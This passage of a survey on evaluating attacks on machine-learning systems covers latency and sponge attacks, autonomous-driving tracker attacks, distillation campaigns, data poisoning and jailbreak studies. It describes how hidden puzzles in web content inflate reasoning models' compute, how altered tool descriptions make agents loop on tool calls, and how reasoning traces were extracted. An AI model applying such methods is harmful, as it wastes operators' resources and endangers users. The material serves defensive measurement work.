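Attacks on detectors add a pattern to an image so that the detector proposes many candidate boxes where there are no objects. The most aggressive version of one such attack, Groundswell, raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000, a factor of 188. Total processing time rose by a factor of only 2.7, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, because removing duplicate boxes had taken up little of that time before the attack. The attack was also easy to notice, since the detector detected only 18% of the objects it had found before.

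Monteuuis and colleagues built a framework called EVADE to test whether such attacks would work in practice. Gu and colleagues report that Monteuuis's team tested all four attacks that had public code, on 15 YOLO detectors and three sets of images. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions, or between larger and smaller models of the same version, so an attacker would need to know exactly which model the target uses. Two of the attacks use one fixed pattern for all images. Those patterns stopped working on a different set of images, even when both sets showed road scenes.

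One of the two is Phantom Sponges. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list it among the attacks that can transfer to other designs, but EVADE's results suggest that such transfer is much more limited than that listing implies.

EVADE also measured how long seven hardware platforms took to remove duplicates from various numbers of boxes. YOLOv5 passes on at most 25,000 boxes, and the newer YOLOv8 at most 8,000. Within these limits, removing duplicates on a graphics processor never exceeded time budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor, attacks on YOLOv5 could cause delays of 2 seconds, while those on YOLOv8 stayed under 500 milliseconds.

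One defence limits the detector to ten reported objects. It reduced the count under attack from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8, but the limit applies after duplicates are removed, so the lower count is not evidence that the compute-heavy step became faster. Another defence, a program that cleans images before detection, brought the count down to 5, the ordinary level. This should save work because it acts before the detector proposes any boxes, but nobody tested it against an attacker who knew about the cleaning. In a different image system, attackers who knew about the defences overcame all 12 simple image-cleaning methods tested.

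EVADE covered one family of detectors and calculated the delays from timing curves instead of measuring each attack on each device, so it does not rule out serious attacks on detectors. It is still good evidence that a slowdown factor measured on one model is a poor predictor of the slowdown on another.

### Reasoning models, agents and shared servers

Newer systems give attackers more to work with, because the amount of computation depends much more on the input. Gu and colleagues collect the main results from 2025 and 2026:

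| Attack | Target | Cost measured | Reported factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBomb | Reasoning models | Output tokens | 6 to 7 |
| OverThink | Reasoning models that read outside content | Reasoning tokens | Up to 46 |
| Beyond Max Tokens | Agents that use tools | Cost per query | Up to 658 |
| From Shield to Target | Language models used as safety filters | Tokens | 13 to 63 |
| Mobius Injection | Networks of agents | 95th-percentile latency | Up to 229 |
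| Fill and Squeeze | Shared language-model servers | Time to first token | 20 to 280 |
| GateDrain | A cloud model shared by many devices | Other users' 99th-percentile latency | 2.3 to 12.8 |

These factors measure different things, so the table is not a ranking.

In OverThink, the attacker hides puzzles in public content that a model will read while answering a user's question. The model spends tokens on the puzzles but still gives a suitable answer, so the user has no obvious reason to complain. Puzzles that work with any content produced a slowdown factor of 46, while puzzles adapted to the surrounding text reached only 7.8.

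The attack on tool-using agents changes a tool's description so that the agent keeps calling the tool. The agent still completes its task but can use more than 60,000 tokens on it. Checking only whether tasks succeed would miss both attacks.

On shared servers, resource-heavy requests often harm users other than the sender. The Fill and Squeeze attack fills the memory that all requests share, which forces other users to wait. In its developers' tests, this did more damage than just making the model write longer answers.

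GateDrain attacks a system in which small devices classify easy images themselves and send uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. Slightly altered images raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, which multiplied the cloud model's load by 2.16. How much this slows other users' requests depends on how busy the cloud model already was. In the simple queueing model, the extra load makes average latency about 15% longer if the cloud model was busy 10% of the time before the attack, but more than four times as long if it was busy 40% of the time. Testers therefore need to measure ordinary users' latency during the attack, as well as the resources the attacked requests use.

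### How output caps limit the factor

Most language-model services set a maximum output length. Once an attack makes the model write up to that limit, the attacker can do no more with a single request, so the largest possible factor for output length is

largest factor = output limit / ordinary output length

If ordinary answers are 200 tokens long, an attack can lengthen them by a factor of at most 20 under a 4,000-token limit and 200 under a 40,000-token limit. The same attack can therefore look ten times more powerful just because the owner set a higher limit. NMTSloth reports that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation. On those models, a translation that normally takes 20 tokens could grow by a factor of 25 to 30.

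The share of the output limit that an attack reaches is a better way to compare attacks on the same model than the increase in output length. Engorgio, which suppresses the stop signal, produced outputs only 2 to 13 times as long as ordinary ones, but they typically reached over 90% of the limit, so a stronger attack could hardly have made them longer at those settings.

An attack on a network with early exits can at most force it to run every layer. In a test of DeepSloth, a small device ran the first layers and sent difficult images to the cloud for the rest. The attack caused the device to send nearly every image to the cloud, which raised average latency from 0.5 milliseconds on one set of images and 7.4 on the other to about 11 on both. Because the baselines differed, the slowdown factors were about 22 and 1.5.

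A lower cap on response length reduces the damage from a single request, but it may do little to protect agents, because it does not limit the number of responses. An agent that makes thirty calls of 2,000 tokens each generates 60,000 tokens without exceeding a 2,000-token cap.

### Attacker cost against victim cost

An amplification factor describes only the victim's side. An attack that doubles the victim's cost may be a bargain for an attacker who can prepare it in milliseconds, and pointless for one who needs an hour per input. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the attacker's effort alongside the factor, which few studies do. The efforts that researchers have reported vary enormously:

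| Attack | Attacker's computing time | Factor for the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacks on ResNet-18, as rebuilt by Müller and Quiring | 25 to 28 minutes per image | At most about 1.03 (energy, from the original study) |
| Separate attack on each input of a spiking network | About 4 minutes per gesture recording | 1.5 to 2.6 (operations) |
| One fixed pattern for a spiking network | About 1 minute in total | 1.09 to 1.24 (operations) |
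| Engorgio | 165 seconds for a reusable prompt | 2 to 13 (output length) |
| DeepSloth | About 2 milliseconds per image | 1.5 to 22 (latency) |

The first attack would be an inefficient way to waste a victim's energy. If the attacker's computer draws 100 watts, preparing one image takes at least 150,000 joules. In the original simulation, the victim used about 0.0016 extra joules each time it processed such an image, so it would have to process the image more than 90 million times to waste as much energy as the attacker used. Müller and Quiring's uniform images avoid this problem because they take almost no time to make, but each one still wastes very little of the victim's energy.

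A fair comparison of the attacker's and victim's costs includes what the attacker spends on development and on every attempt, successful or not, and only the extra cost that the attack causes the victim. Suppose an attacker spends $500 on development and sends 100,000 requests at a tenth of a cent each. Half of them work, and each of those costs the victim an extra 5 cents. The attacker has spent $600 to cause $2,500 of damage, a ratio of about 4. Comparing the damage from one successful request with the price of that request would give a ratio of 50.

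Who pays for the extra work also matters. An attacker who uses their own account on a pay-per-token service is charged for the long outputs, but if they hide a puzzle on a web page, whoever runs the models that read it pays instead. Gu and colleagues warn against dismissing attacks on physical safety because they are expensive, since an attacker may be willing to spend a great deal to delay a single action by one vehicle.

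## Whole-system tests: when a poor score becomes a failure

A whole-system test runs the complete pipeline, in simulation or on hardware, and measures an outcome such as a missed deadline, a collision or a loss of service. Most of the evidence comes from research on self-driving cars. *AD²* (2026) distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the system processes recorded sensor data, and testers compare its decisions with an expert driver's. In a closed-loop test, each decision affects what happens next, so if the car brakes late, a pedestrian ahead appears closer in the next camera image. Only a closed-loop test can show whether the car recovers from an error or crashes.

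Closed-loop driving tests often measure route completion, the share of a planned route that the car finishes. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also counts collisions, departures from the road and long stops, because a car that freezes can have the same route completion as one that swerves off the road.

### From a slow stage to a missed deadline

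Suppose a pipeline normally takes a time T, and the attacked stage accounts for a share f of it. The attack multiplies that stage's time by A, its amplification factor, and leaves the rest unchanged. The total becomes (1 − f)T + AfT, so the slowdown of the whole pipeline is

A_e2e = 1 + f(A − 1)

The system misses a deadline D only if A_e2e × T is greater than D, which means

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

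If a stage takes 10 of a pipeline's 50 milliseconds, f is 0.2. With a deadline of 100 milliseconds, the limit for A is 1 + 1/0.2 = 6. The pipeline takes 90 milliseconds when A is 5, which meets the deadline, and 140 milliseconds when A is 10, which misses it. If the stage took only 2.5 milliseconds of the 50, the limit would be 21.

These formulas come from the survey of latency attacks by Gu and colleagues, which assumes that the stages run one after another. Some systems start on the next image while a later stage finishes the previous one. In those systems, slowing a stage down reduces the number of images processed per second only once that stage becomes the slowest.

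### SlowTrack: from slow tracking to simulated crashes

After detecting objects, a self-driving system usually tracks them by linking detections of the same object across images to estimate its movement. The more objects the tracker stores, the more computation it needs. It stores an object for a while after losing sight of it, in case something is only blocking the camera's view.

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) exploits both properties. Its altered images make false objects appear in one region after another, and make each group reappear just before the tracker would delete it, so the tracker's list keeps growing even if the detector limits the number of objects per image.

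On average, the attack slowed tracking by a factor of 453.8 and the whole perception pipeline by 28.4. These figures are the added time divided by the normal time, so tracking normally took about 28.4/453.8, or 6%, of the total. The share varied widely between pipelines. These results are for one graphics card and one set of videos:

| Pipeline | Added tracking time, as a multiple of normal | Added total time, as a multiple of normal | Tracking's normal share | Total time under attack |
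|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairMOT | 279.5 | 38.4 | 14% | 1,731 ms |
| SORT | 225.5 | 50.9 | 23% | 1,082 ms |
| ByteTrack | 168.7 | 9.5 | 6% | 621 ms |
| BoT-SORT | 59.1 | 25.3 | 43% | 4,101 ms |

BoT-SORT's tracking slowed down the least, but its pipeline had by far the longest delay because the pipeline was already slow and tracking took up much of its normal running time.

Ma and colleagues then inserted perception delays into Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator, in one scenario where another car changed lanes and one where the simulated car approached an intersection with a stop sign. The simulated car crashed in 76 of 80 runs (95%) under SlowTrack and in none without an attack. Two older attacks that targeted only detection caused crashes in 20% and 41% of runs. *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also found that delayed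 perception significantly changed how a simulated car responded to another vehicle and to a traffic signal.

But the published delays don't fully explain the crash rates. SlowTrack raised ByteTrack's latency to 621 milliseconds and caused crashes in 85% of runs, while one of the older attacks raised BoT-SORT's latency to 2,460 milliseconds and caused crashes in only 45%. The experiment is good evidence that slow perception can cause crashes, but it doesn't reliably show how many crashes a given delay would cause.

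### TrackFlood: the effect of the attack budget

Many newer detectors do the same amount of work on every image because they don't need a separate step to remove duplicate boxes. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could still overload the tracker that follows such a detector. They added a fixed pattern to recorded road scenes and timed the pipeline on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots. The deadline was 33 milliseconds per image, or 30 images per second.

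The detectors' own processing time changed by at most 1%. The effect on the whole pipeline depended strongly on the attack budget, which allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 in the standard test and up to 32 in a stress test.

| Detector and tracker | Slowdown, 8 levels | Deadlines missed, 8 levels | Slowdown, 32 levels | Deadlines missed, 32 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 and ByteTrack | 1.47 | 0% | 6.90 | 62% |
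| YOLOv10 and OC-SORT | 2.11 | 0% | 13.54 | 100% |
| RT-DETR and ByteTrack | 1.09 | 0% | 1.90 | 26% |
| RT-DETR and BoT-SORT with camera-motion correction | 1.06 | 85% | 1.76 | 100% |

The last pipeline had the smallest slowdown but missed the most deadlines because it had almost no time to spare. It missed 70% of its deadlines even with a budget of 4 levels, when the attack caused no measurable slowdown. At 8 levels it missed 85%, but the attack probably caused only about 15 percentage points of that, so the miss rate under attack is hard to interpret without the normal miss rate.

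### Wrong detections and the tracker's memory

A tracker can also protect a car from wrong detections, because it keeps an object on its list when the detector briefly misses it. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, considered a tracker that deletes an object only after 60 consecutive misses, or two seconds of video. If the detector finds the object once in every 60 images, the tracker never deletes it. They concluded that an attack needs a success rate of over 98% (59/60 is 98.3%) to affect the tracker, which no published attack had achieved.

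That figure assumes the attack's failures are evenly spread. Suppose a stop sign appears in 600 images. An attack that fails on every 60th image succeeds 98.3% of the time but never removes the sign from the list. An attack that succeeds on 60 images in a row and fails on the other 540 removes the sign, even though its success rate is 10%.

Jia and colleagues also bypassed the tracker's memory with an attack that slightly shifts an object's detected position, so that the tracker calculates a false speed and direction. On 20 recorded video clips, the attack needed an average of two to three altered images. With three altered images, it succeeded nearly every time, while an attack that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time.

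Later closed-loop tests support the general warning but contradict 98% as a fixed requirement. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs with published attack patterns and filmed them from different distances. They then made a simulated car miss the sign at the measured rates. The most effective pattern hid the sign 71.2% of the time on average, but no pattern made the car cross the stop line illegally at 25 to 35 miles per hour. The patterns worked best from far away, and the car recognised the sign before it had to brake.

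Wang and colleagues made two changes to the attacks. They matched the sign sizes used in designing the pattern to those a camera records during an approach, and they concentrated on the distances at which a missed sign affects braking. These are the results for one detector, YOLOv2, at 25 miles per hour, with ten runs per row:

| Attack | Average success against the detector | Success at the critical distances | Stop-sign violations |
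|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| With realistic sign sizes | 74.2% | 54.7% | 90% |
| With critical distances | 78.6% | 67.1% | 100% |
| With both changes | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% |

Using realistic sign sizes raised the average success rate by only three points but caused violations in nine of ten runs. On another detector, YOLOv5, an attack with an average success rate of 62.3% caused a violation in every run at 35 miles per hour. Wang and colleagues also tested an existing T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians. The original pattern caused collisions in about 47% of runs, which rose to 82% after the changes.

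Whether an attack causes a violation also depends on the car's tracker settings and how hard it brakes. In a separate test at 35 miles per hour, one original stop-sign attack caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another when the car braked gently. When the car braked hard, the attack caused no violations with either setting.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign. If there are 20 such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance at each, it succeeds only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The same memory should help an attacker who wants a false sign to appear, since one false detection could be enough.

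### Queues and other users

The GateDrain attack slows other users' requests by making small devices send easy images to a shared cloud model. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (*GateDrain*, 2026) timed such a model on a real chip and simulated its queue. The model took 27.4 milliseconds per image, so it could process about 36.5 images per second.

Ordinary users and attackers each gave their devices 25 images per second. Without the attack, the devices passed on 23 of these 50 images, which kept the cloud model busy 63% of the time. The attack multiplied the demand from the attackers' devices by 2.16, which raised the total to 36.5 images per second, all that the cloud model could handle. The table shows the 99th-percentile latency for ordinary users:

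| How requests arrived | Normal | Under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 166 ms | 1,737 ms | 10.46 |
| At regular intervals, all users at once | 757 ms | 1,712 ms | 2.26 |
| At regular intervals, users at different times | 133 ms | 1,702 ms | 12.8 |
| In batches of four | 302 ms | 1,643 ms | 5.44 |

Latency under attack was nearly the same in every case because the system held at most 64 requests, which take about 1.75 seconds to process, and rejected any beyond that. The factors therefore differ mainly because the normal latencies do. A longer queue would have meant fewer rejections and longer waits.

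When attackers controlled 40% of the images instead of half, the server had a little spare capacity, and its 99th-percentile latency was between 0.27 and 1.06 seconds, depending on how requests arrived.

### Caps and fallback behaviour

Capping the work that enters a stage can prevent an overload, but it may also discard useful work. In the TrackFlood experiments, passing at most ten detections per image to the tracker reduced the slowdown for RT-DETR and ByteTrack from 1.08 to 1.01, but it also discarded 58% of the detections in ordinary images. The cap would not be worthwhile at the standard attack budget, since this pipeline missed no deadlines without it.

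Another defence, *TrackShield* (2026), limits the work inside the tracker and removes objects that are probably false. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, it cut the share of 50-millisecond deadlines missed under SlowTrack from 100% to 0.7% but did not restore tracking accuracy, so the car would receive an inaccurate list of objects on time.

The consequences of a missed deadline depend on the system's fallback, which is its response to a late or missing result. A car might continue with its last plan, slow down or stop. Stopping may prevent a collision, but it also lets an attacker immobilise the car. A test that counts only collisions would not detect this failure, because a permanently stopped car would get a perfect score unless something hit it.

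Fallbacks can also turn a delay into lower accuracy. *Denial of Deadline* (2026) simulates a system that uses a small model's quick answer unless a cloud model's better answer arrives in time. Short bursts of requests overloaded the cloud model before extra servers could start. The 99th-percentile latency for ordinary users rose from about 100 milliseconds to several seconds, well above the 250-millisecond target, so the system discarded better answers it had already paid for.

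In another GateDrain test, a limit on total cloud use by logged-out users cut ordinary users' 99th-percentile latency from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But it rejected 52% of the cloud requests from legitimate logged-out users, who got the small model's answer instead. The estimated accuracy for all ordinary users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%, which a test that measured only latency would have missed.

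### What simulation cannot show

A simulated crash rate applies only to the chosen scenarios, software and fallback. It can't show how often real attackers would create those conditions, or whether other sensors or a human driver would prevent the crash. A small number of runs adds uncertainty. Even if a car has no violations in ten independent runs, its true violation rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

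Simulations also often replace part of the attack with a measured effect. Ma and colleagues inserted delays instead of showing altered images to a moving car, and they say it is unclear whether SlowTrack would work in the physical world. Wang and colleagues filmed real signs, but their simulation dropped detections at random within each distance range. Real misses probably come in longer runs, because successive images look alike. Longer runs make it easier for a tracker to lose the sign, so the simulation may understate the danger. The GateDrain simulation left out network delays.

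Physical experiments can fill some of these gaps. *SlowPerception* (2024) used a projector to display attack patterns in driving environments and filmed them from a car's point of view. The average perception delay was 2.5 seconds, shorter than in the digital version but long enough for a car at 10 metres per second to travel 25 metres. The reported 97% collision rate, however, came from a simulator.

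*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware, citing the stop-sign attacks that fooled detectors without affecting the car. Tests of CP-FREEZER, an attack that sends false messages between vehicles, come closer to this. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the attack delayed processing by more than three seconds per frame and succeeded in every test on a real vehicle testbed, but none of the perception attacks they compare had a full test on the road.

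## Reports from deployed systems and practitioners

Laboratory testers know how many attacks they made, so they can calculate a success rate. A company that runs an AI service knows only about the attacks it noticed, and usually publishes only some of those. Its reports can still show which attacks happen and roughly how large they are.

### Copying campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

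In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies and published much larger counts. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives totals for five of the companies. The last column shows each total divided by the length of the period.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
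| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate is more than three times as high. In February, Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. The campaigns may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have become better at finding them.

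The counts could be too high or too low. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that common ways of drawing out a model's reasoning also have harmless uses, which makes copying hard to detect. On the other hand, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that some companies bought saved conversations from resellers. Copying a model from purchased transcripts requires no queries, so it would not appear in the counts.

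Campaigns also differ in how they spread queries across accounts. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* puts Alibaba's peak at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. If all of those accounts were active that day, they averaged about 860 exchanges each. OpenAI described a different pattern in July 2026, when people tried to extract the reasoning that its models normally hide. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days, an average of four per user. A daily limit of 100 queries per account would have severely restricted the first campaign but not affected the second. Laboratory studies usually state an attacker's total number of queries, but to limit that total, a model's owner has to work out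 which accounts belong together.

The public evidence for who was responsible is uneven. Anthropic says it matched network addresses, payment methods and other account data to particular companies. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the July activity, but Johnson notes that it cited no technical evidence. The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). At least some of the agencies' dates look wrong. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound".

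None of these disclosures is enough to calculate extraction fidelity, which requires the copy's and the original's answers to the same inputs. The agencies say copying is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but they give only rough volumes ("billions of tokens") and no measure of how good the copies are. Where a company has released its model, outsiders could compare that model's answers with Claude's, but they would also need a baseline from a similar model trained without access to Claude.

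### What the developers' defence figures measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new safeguards cut copiers' data collection by about 90% to 99%. The effect on the copies could be much smaller, because one percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is still 1.5 million, and the six attacks that Liu and colleagues compared used only 1,000 queries each. The estimate also excludes any copying that Anthropic failed to detect.

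EconoTimes adds that Anthropic's classifiers could block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. This false-positive rate should be reported with recall, the share of copying requests that are caught, but Anthropic can't calculate recall without knowing how many it missed.

OpenAI reported that attempts to extract hidden reasoning in an internal test succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). At those rates, 16,000 independent attempts would produce about 8,600 successes against the older model and 32 against the newer one.

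This is closer to an evasion rate than to extraction fidelity, because it counts how often the model revealed something, not how well anyone could copy it. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that, to study copying, OpenAI separately trained one student model on exact reasoning and another on the summaries that users see. The first generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. The same article says that six AI models acted as the attackers in the internal test. Their failures are weaker evidence about methods they didn't try, and OpenAI had called the July method new.

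The defence also has a drawback that neither percentage measures. O'Shei objects that customers need to see a model's reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong.

### Contaminated data

Attackers have tried to poison deployed systems for years. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports, so spammers report their own messages as legitimate. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Google's Elie Bursztein counted at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. Google could estimate what share of the reports was poisoned if it identified the accounts involved, but outsiders can't estimate it from the number of attempts alone.

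Contamination of the open web is harder to measure. The Pravda network, a group of websites that spread Russian propaganda, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found such claims in only 5% of answers from four chatbots and attributed most of them to topics on which reliable sources had published little.

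The two studies asked different questions, so the gap between their results doesn't show that either is wrong. Neither result is a poisoning percentage, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how many of the articles entered a training set, and some chatbots search the web while answering, so they could have repeated an article they had never trained on. The laboratory finding that 250 documents can be enough for a simple backdoor may not apply to these 3.6 million articles, because a backdoor uses a rare trigger that clean text doesn't contradict, while a false claim about a well-known event competes with many accurate reports.

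### Stolen computing time

In *LLMjacking* (2024), the cloud security company Sysdig described thieves using stolen cloud passwords to run language models at the account owners' expense. Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose over $46,000 a day if the thieves used the account to its limits.

The amplification factor would not detect this kind of abuse, because the thief sends ordinary requests at ordinary cost, which gives a factor of about 1. The damage comes from the number of requests and from who pays for them. An owner could detect it better by tracking spending per account than by testing for unusually expensive inputs. Some of the copying campaigns had the same effect. The Hacker News reports that resellers used stolen cards and access keys belonging to legitimate businesses.

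Well-documented cases of criminals using sponge inputs are hard to find. Such attacks may be rare, or system owners may blame the slow server and high bill on heavy demand.

### Evasion of deployed filters

The clearest figures come from researchers who attack commercial products. In 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber added text from a video game to malicious files and tested them against Cylance's antivirus software, which relied on machine learning. Close to 90% of the 384 files evaded detection. This is a true evasion rate because the number of files tested is known, but it covers only one technique against one version of the product.

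Reports of what attackers do on their own don't include the total number of attempts. Shen, Chen and colleagues, in *"Do Anything Now"* (2023), collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online over about a year. The collection doesn't record how often users tried each prompt or how often it worked, so the researchers had to test the prompts to find out whether they were effective. The five best succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Testing collected prompts this way uses realistic attacks and a known number of attempts, but the sample is skewed because people share successful prompts more than failed ones.

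The table shows how little of the six metrics an outsider can recover from these accounts.

| Account | What an outsider can calculate | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Copying campaigns | Queries per day or per account | Extraction fidelity |
| Developers' defences against copying | Success rate in an internal test; a limit on false positives | Recall; fidelity of the copies that remain |
| False reports to Gmail | Number of large attempts | Poisoning percentage |
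| Pravda network | Share of chatbot answers that repeat false claims | Poisoning percentage |
| Stolen cloud accounts | Possible cost per day | Amplification factor |
| Cylance test | Evasion rate for the tested files | Evasion rate in ordinary use |
| Shared jailbreaks | Success rate when researchers repeat them | Success rate among real users |

None of them covers latency. Nearly 3 million extra exchanges a day could slow a service for its other customers, but Anthropic's published counts don't show whether this happened.

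### Incident databases

Several organisations collect cases like these. The AI Incident Database gathers news reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, and records the date, the people harmed and the companies allegedly responsible. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news articles. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a collection that describes attacks on AI systems step by step. ATLAS includes exercises by researchers as well as real attacks, so counting every case would overstate the number of real attacks.

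None of these collections can give an attack success rate, because they don't count failed attempts. Suppose one chatbot has ten recorded incidents and another has two. If attackers made a million attempts on the first and 1,000 on the second, the success rate is 200 times as high for the second.

Selective reporting makes comparisons even less reliable. Journalists write about famous companies and unusual failures, and companies choose which cases to disclose. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it chose notable and novel cases, not typical ones. A rise in recorded incidents can therefore reflect more attacks, more users, more journalists covering the subject or a company's decision to publish more.

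The bias also differs between metrics. Databases are likely to undercount evasion, backdoors and model extraction most, however common they are, because these attacks are harder for the public to see than a chatbot that insults people or a car that stops in traffic. A successful evasion attack is one that the filter missed, a backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger, and copying a model leaves the original working normally. The databases are still useful for checking a threat model, since one well-documented case refutes the claim that nobody would attempt the attack.

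### Surveys of practitioners

Interviews and surveys reach organisations that never publish their incidents. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed people responsible for machine learning and for security at 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to protect their models. Asked which attack would hurt them most, the organisations chose poisoning most often, followed by model stealing. These answers describe what organisations feared, which may differ from what attackers were doing.

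*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 139 practitioners about the attacks they feared and the attacks they had experienced. Some reported attacks on their own systems, but no characteristic of an organisation predicted whether it had been attacked. People who already knew about machine-learning security judged the threats differently from those who didn't. The concerns practitioners report therefore partly reflect their training, and untrained teams may also fail to recognise attacks.

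More recent surveys find higher rates of attack, but they define attacks broadly. Gartner, a research company, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in 2025. Of these, 32% said their organisation had experienced an attack on an AI application through its prompts in the previous year, and 29% an attack on the infrastructure behind their generative AI. These percentages count organisations with at least one attack, successful or not, so they don't measure how often attacks occur or succeed.

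IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach and found that 13% had suffered a breach of an AI model or application. Because the sample included only breached organisations, 13% isn't the risk for an average organisation. Of those with an AI breach, 97% lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. This suggests that many attackers got in through ordinary security failures, which none of the six metrics would reveal.

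These surveys concentrate on incidents, worries and defences, so they offer almost no evidence of how many organisations track an evasion rate or extraction fidelity. Interviews give some reason to expect that few do. Mink and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 practitioners for *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats major"* and found that many could not assess their risk from such attacks, and that their employers gave them little reason to try.

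### Whether real attackers use the methods in papers

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that research has diverged from practice. Many researchers measure robustness against an attacker who uses a model's gradients to find the smallest effective change to an input. The real attackers in their case studies used methods that required fewer resources. For example, attackers blurred, cropped or altered company logos to get fake login pages past a detector that analysed the pages' appearance. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that researchers should state what resources an attack requires and consider the whole system, because an attacker will normally choose the method that works with the fewest resources.

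The reports from deployed systems mostly support them. Skylight Cyber's attack used text from a video game and required no gradients at attack time, and spammers poisoned Gmail's filter by pressing a button. Anthropic describes campaigns that sent very large numbers of fairly normal prompts, while the laboratory methods that recover a network's exact weights work only on small networks. The owner of the fake-login detector would learn very little from robust accuracy under a change of 8 brightness levels, because blurring a logo can change the image far more than that.

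One reply is that attackers use simple methods only because those still work. If system owners block them, some attackers will move to harder ones, as the July campaign against OpenAI suggests. That campaign required a technical discovery, but thousands of accounts could then repeat the attack. Automation can also make sophisticated attacks easier to carry out, and AI agents that break defences without human help would make them easier still.

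Another reply is that a worst-case test doesn't have to imitate a typical attacker. An owner who needs to know how much damage a determined attacker could do should test against a strong one, even if most attackers are lazy. This justifies keeping gradient-based tests, but not treating their results as a forecast of losses. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), a later survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, found that every threat model it examined applied to some real systems, but that researchers often give the attacker more information than real attackers would have.

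The absence of reported attacks is weak evidence about whether attacks are happening. If an owner has an independent 10% chance of noticing each attack, there is still a 5% chance (0.9²⁸) that they notice none of 28 attacks. A crude flood of requests is much easier to notice, so seeing none for a year is some evidence that none occurred. For a backdoor that only its maker can trigger, the chance of noticing may be close to zero, and a year without noticing anything is then almost no evidence that the model is free of backdoors.

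## What laws, standards and regulators require

Few organisations seem to track these six metrics voluntarily, so outside requirements matter. The European Union's AI Act and the main general standards name some metrics and many kinds of test, but they mostly let developers set the pass mark. Rules for cars and aircraft more often set fixed numbers, although most of those numbers concern hardware failures rather than a model's mistakes.

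### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main technical requirements on high-risk systems. These include safety components of products such as machinery and toys, and many systems used in education, employment and law enforcement. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in all three.

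| Property | Required level | What it covers | Metric |
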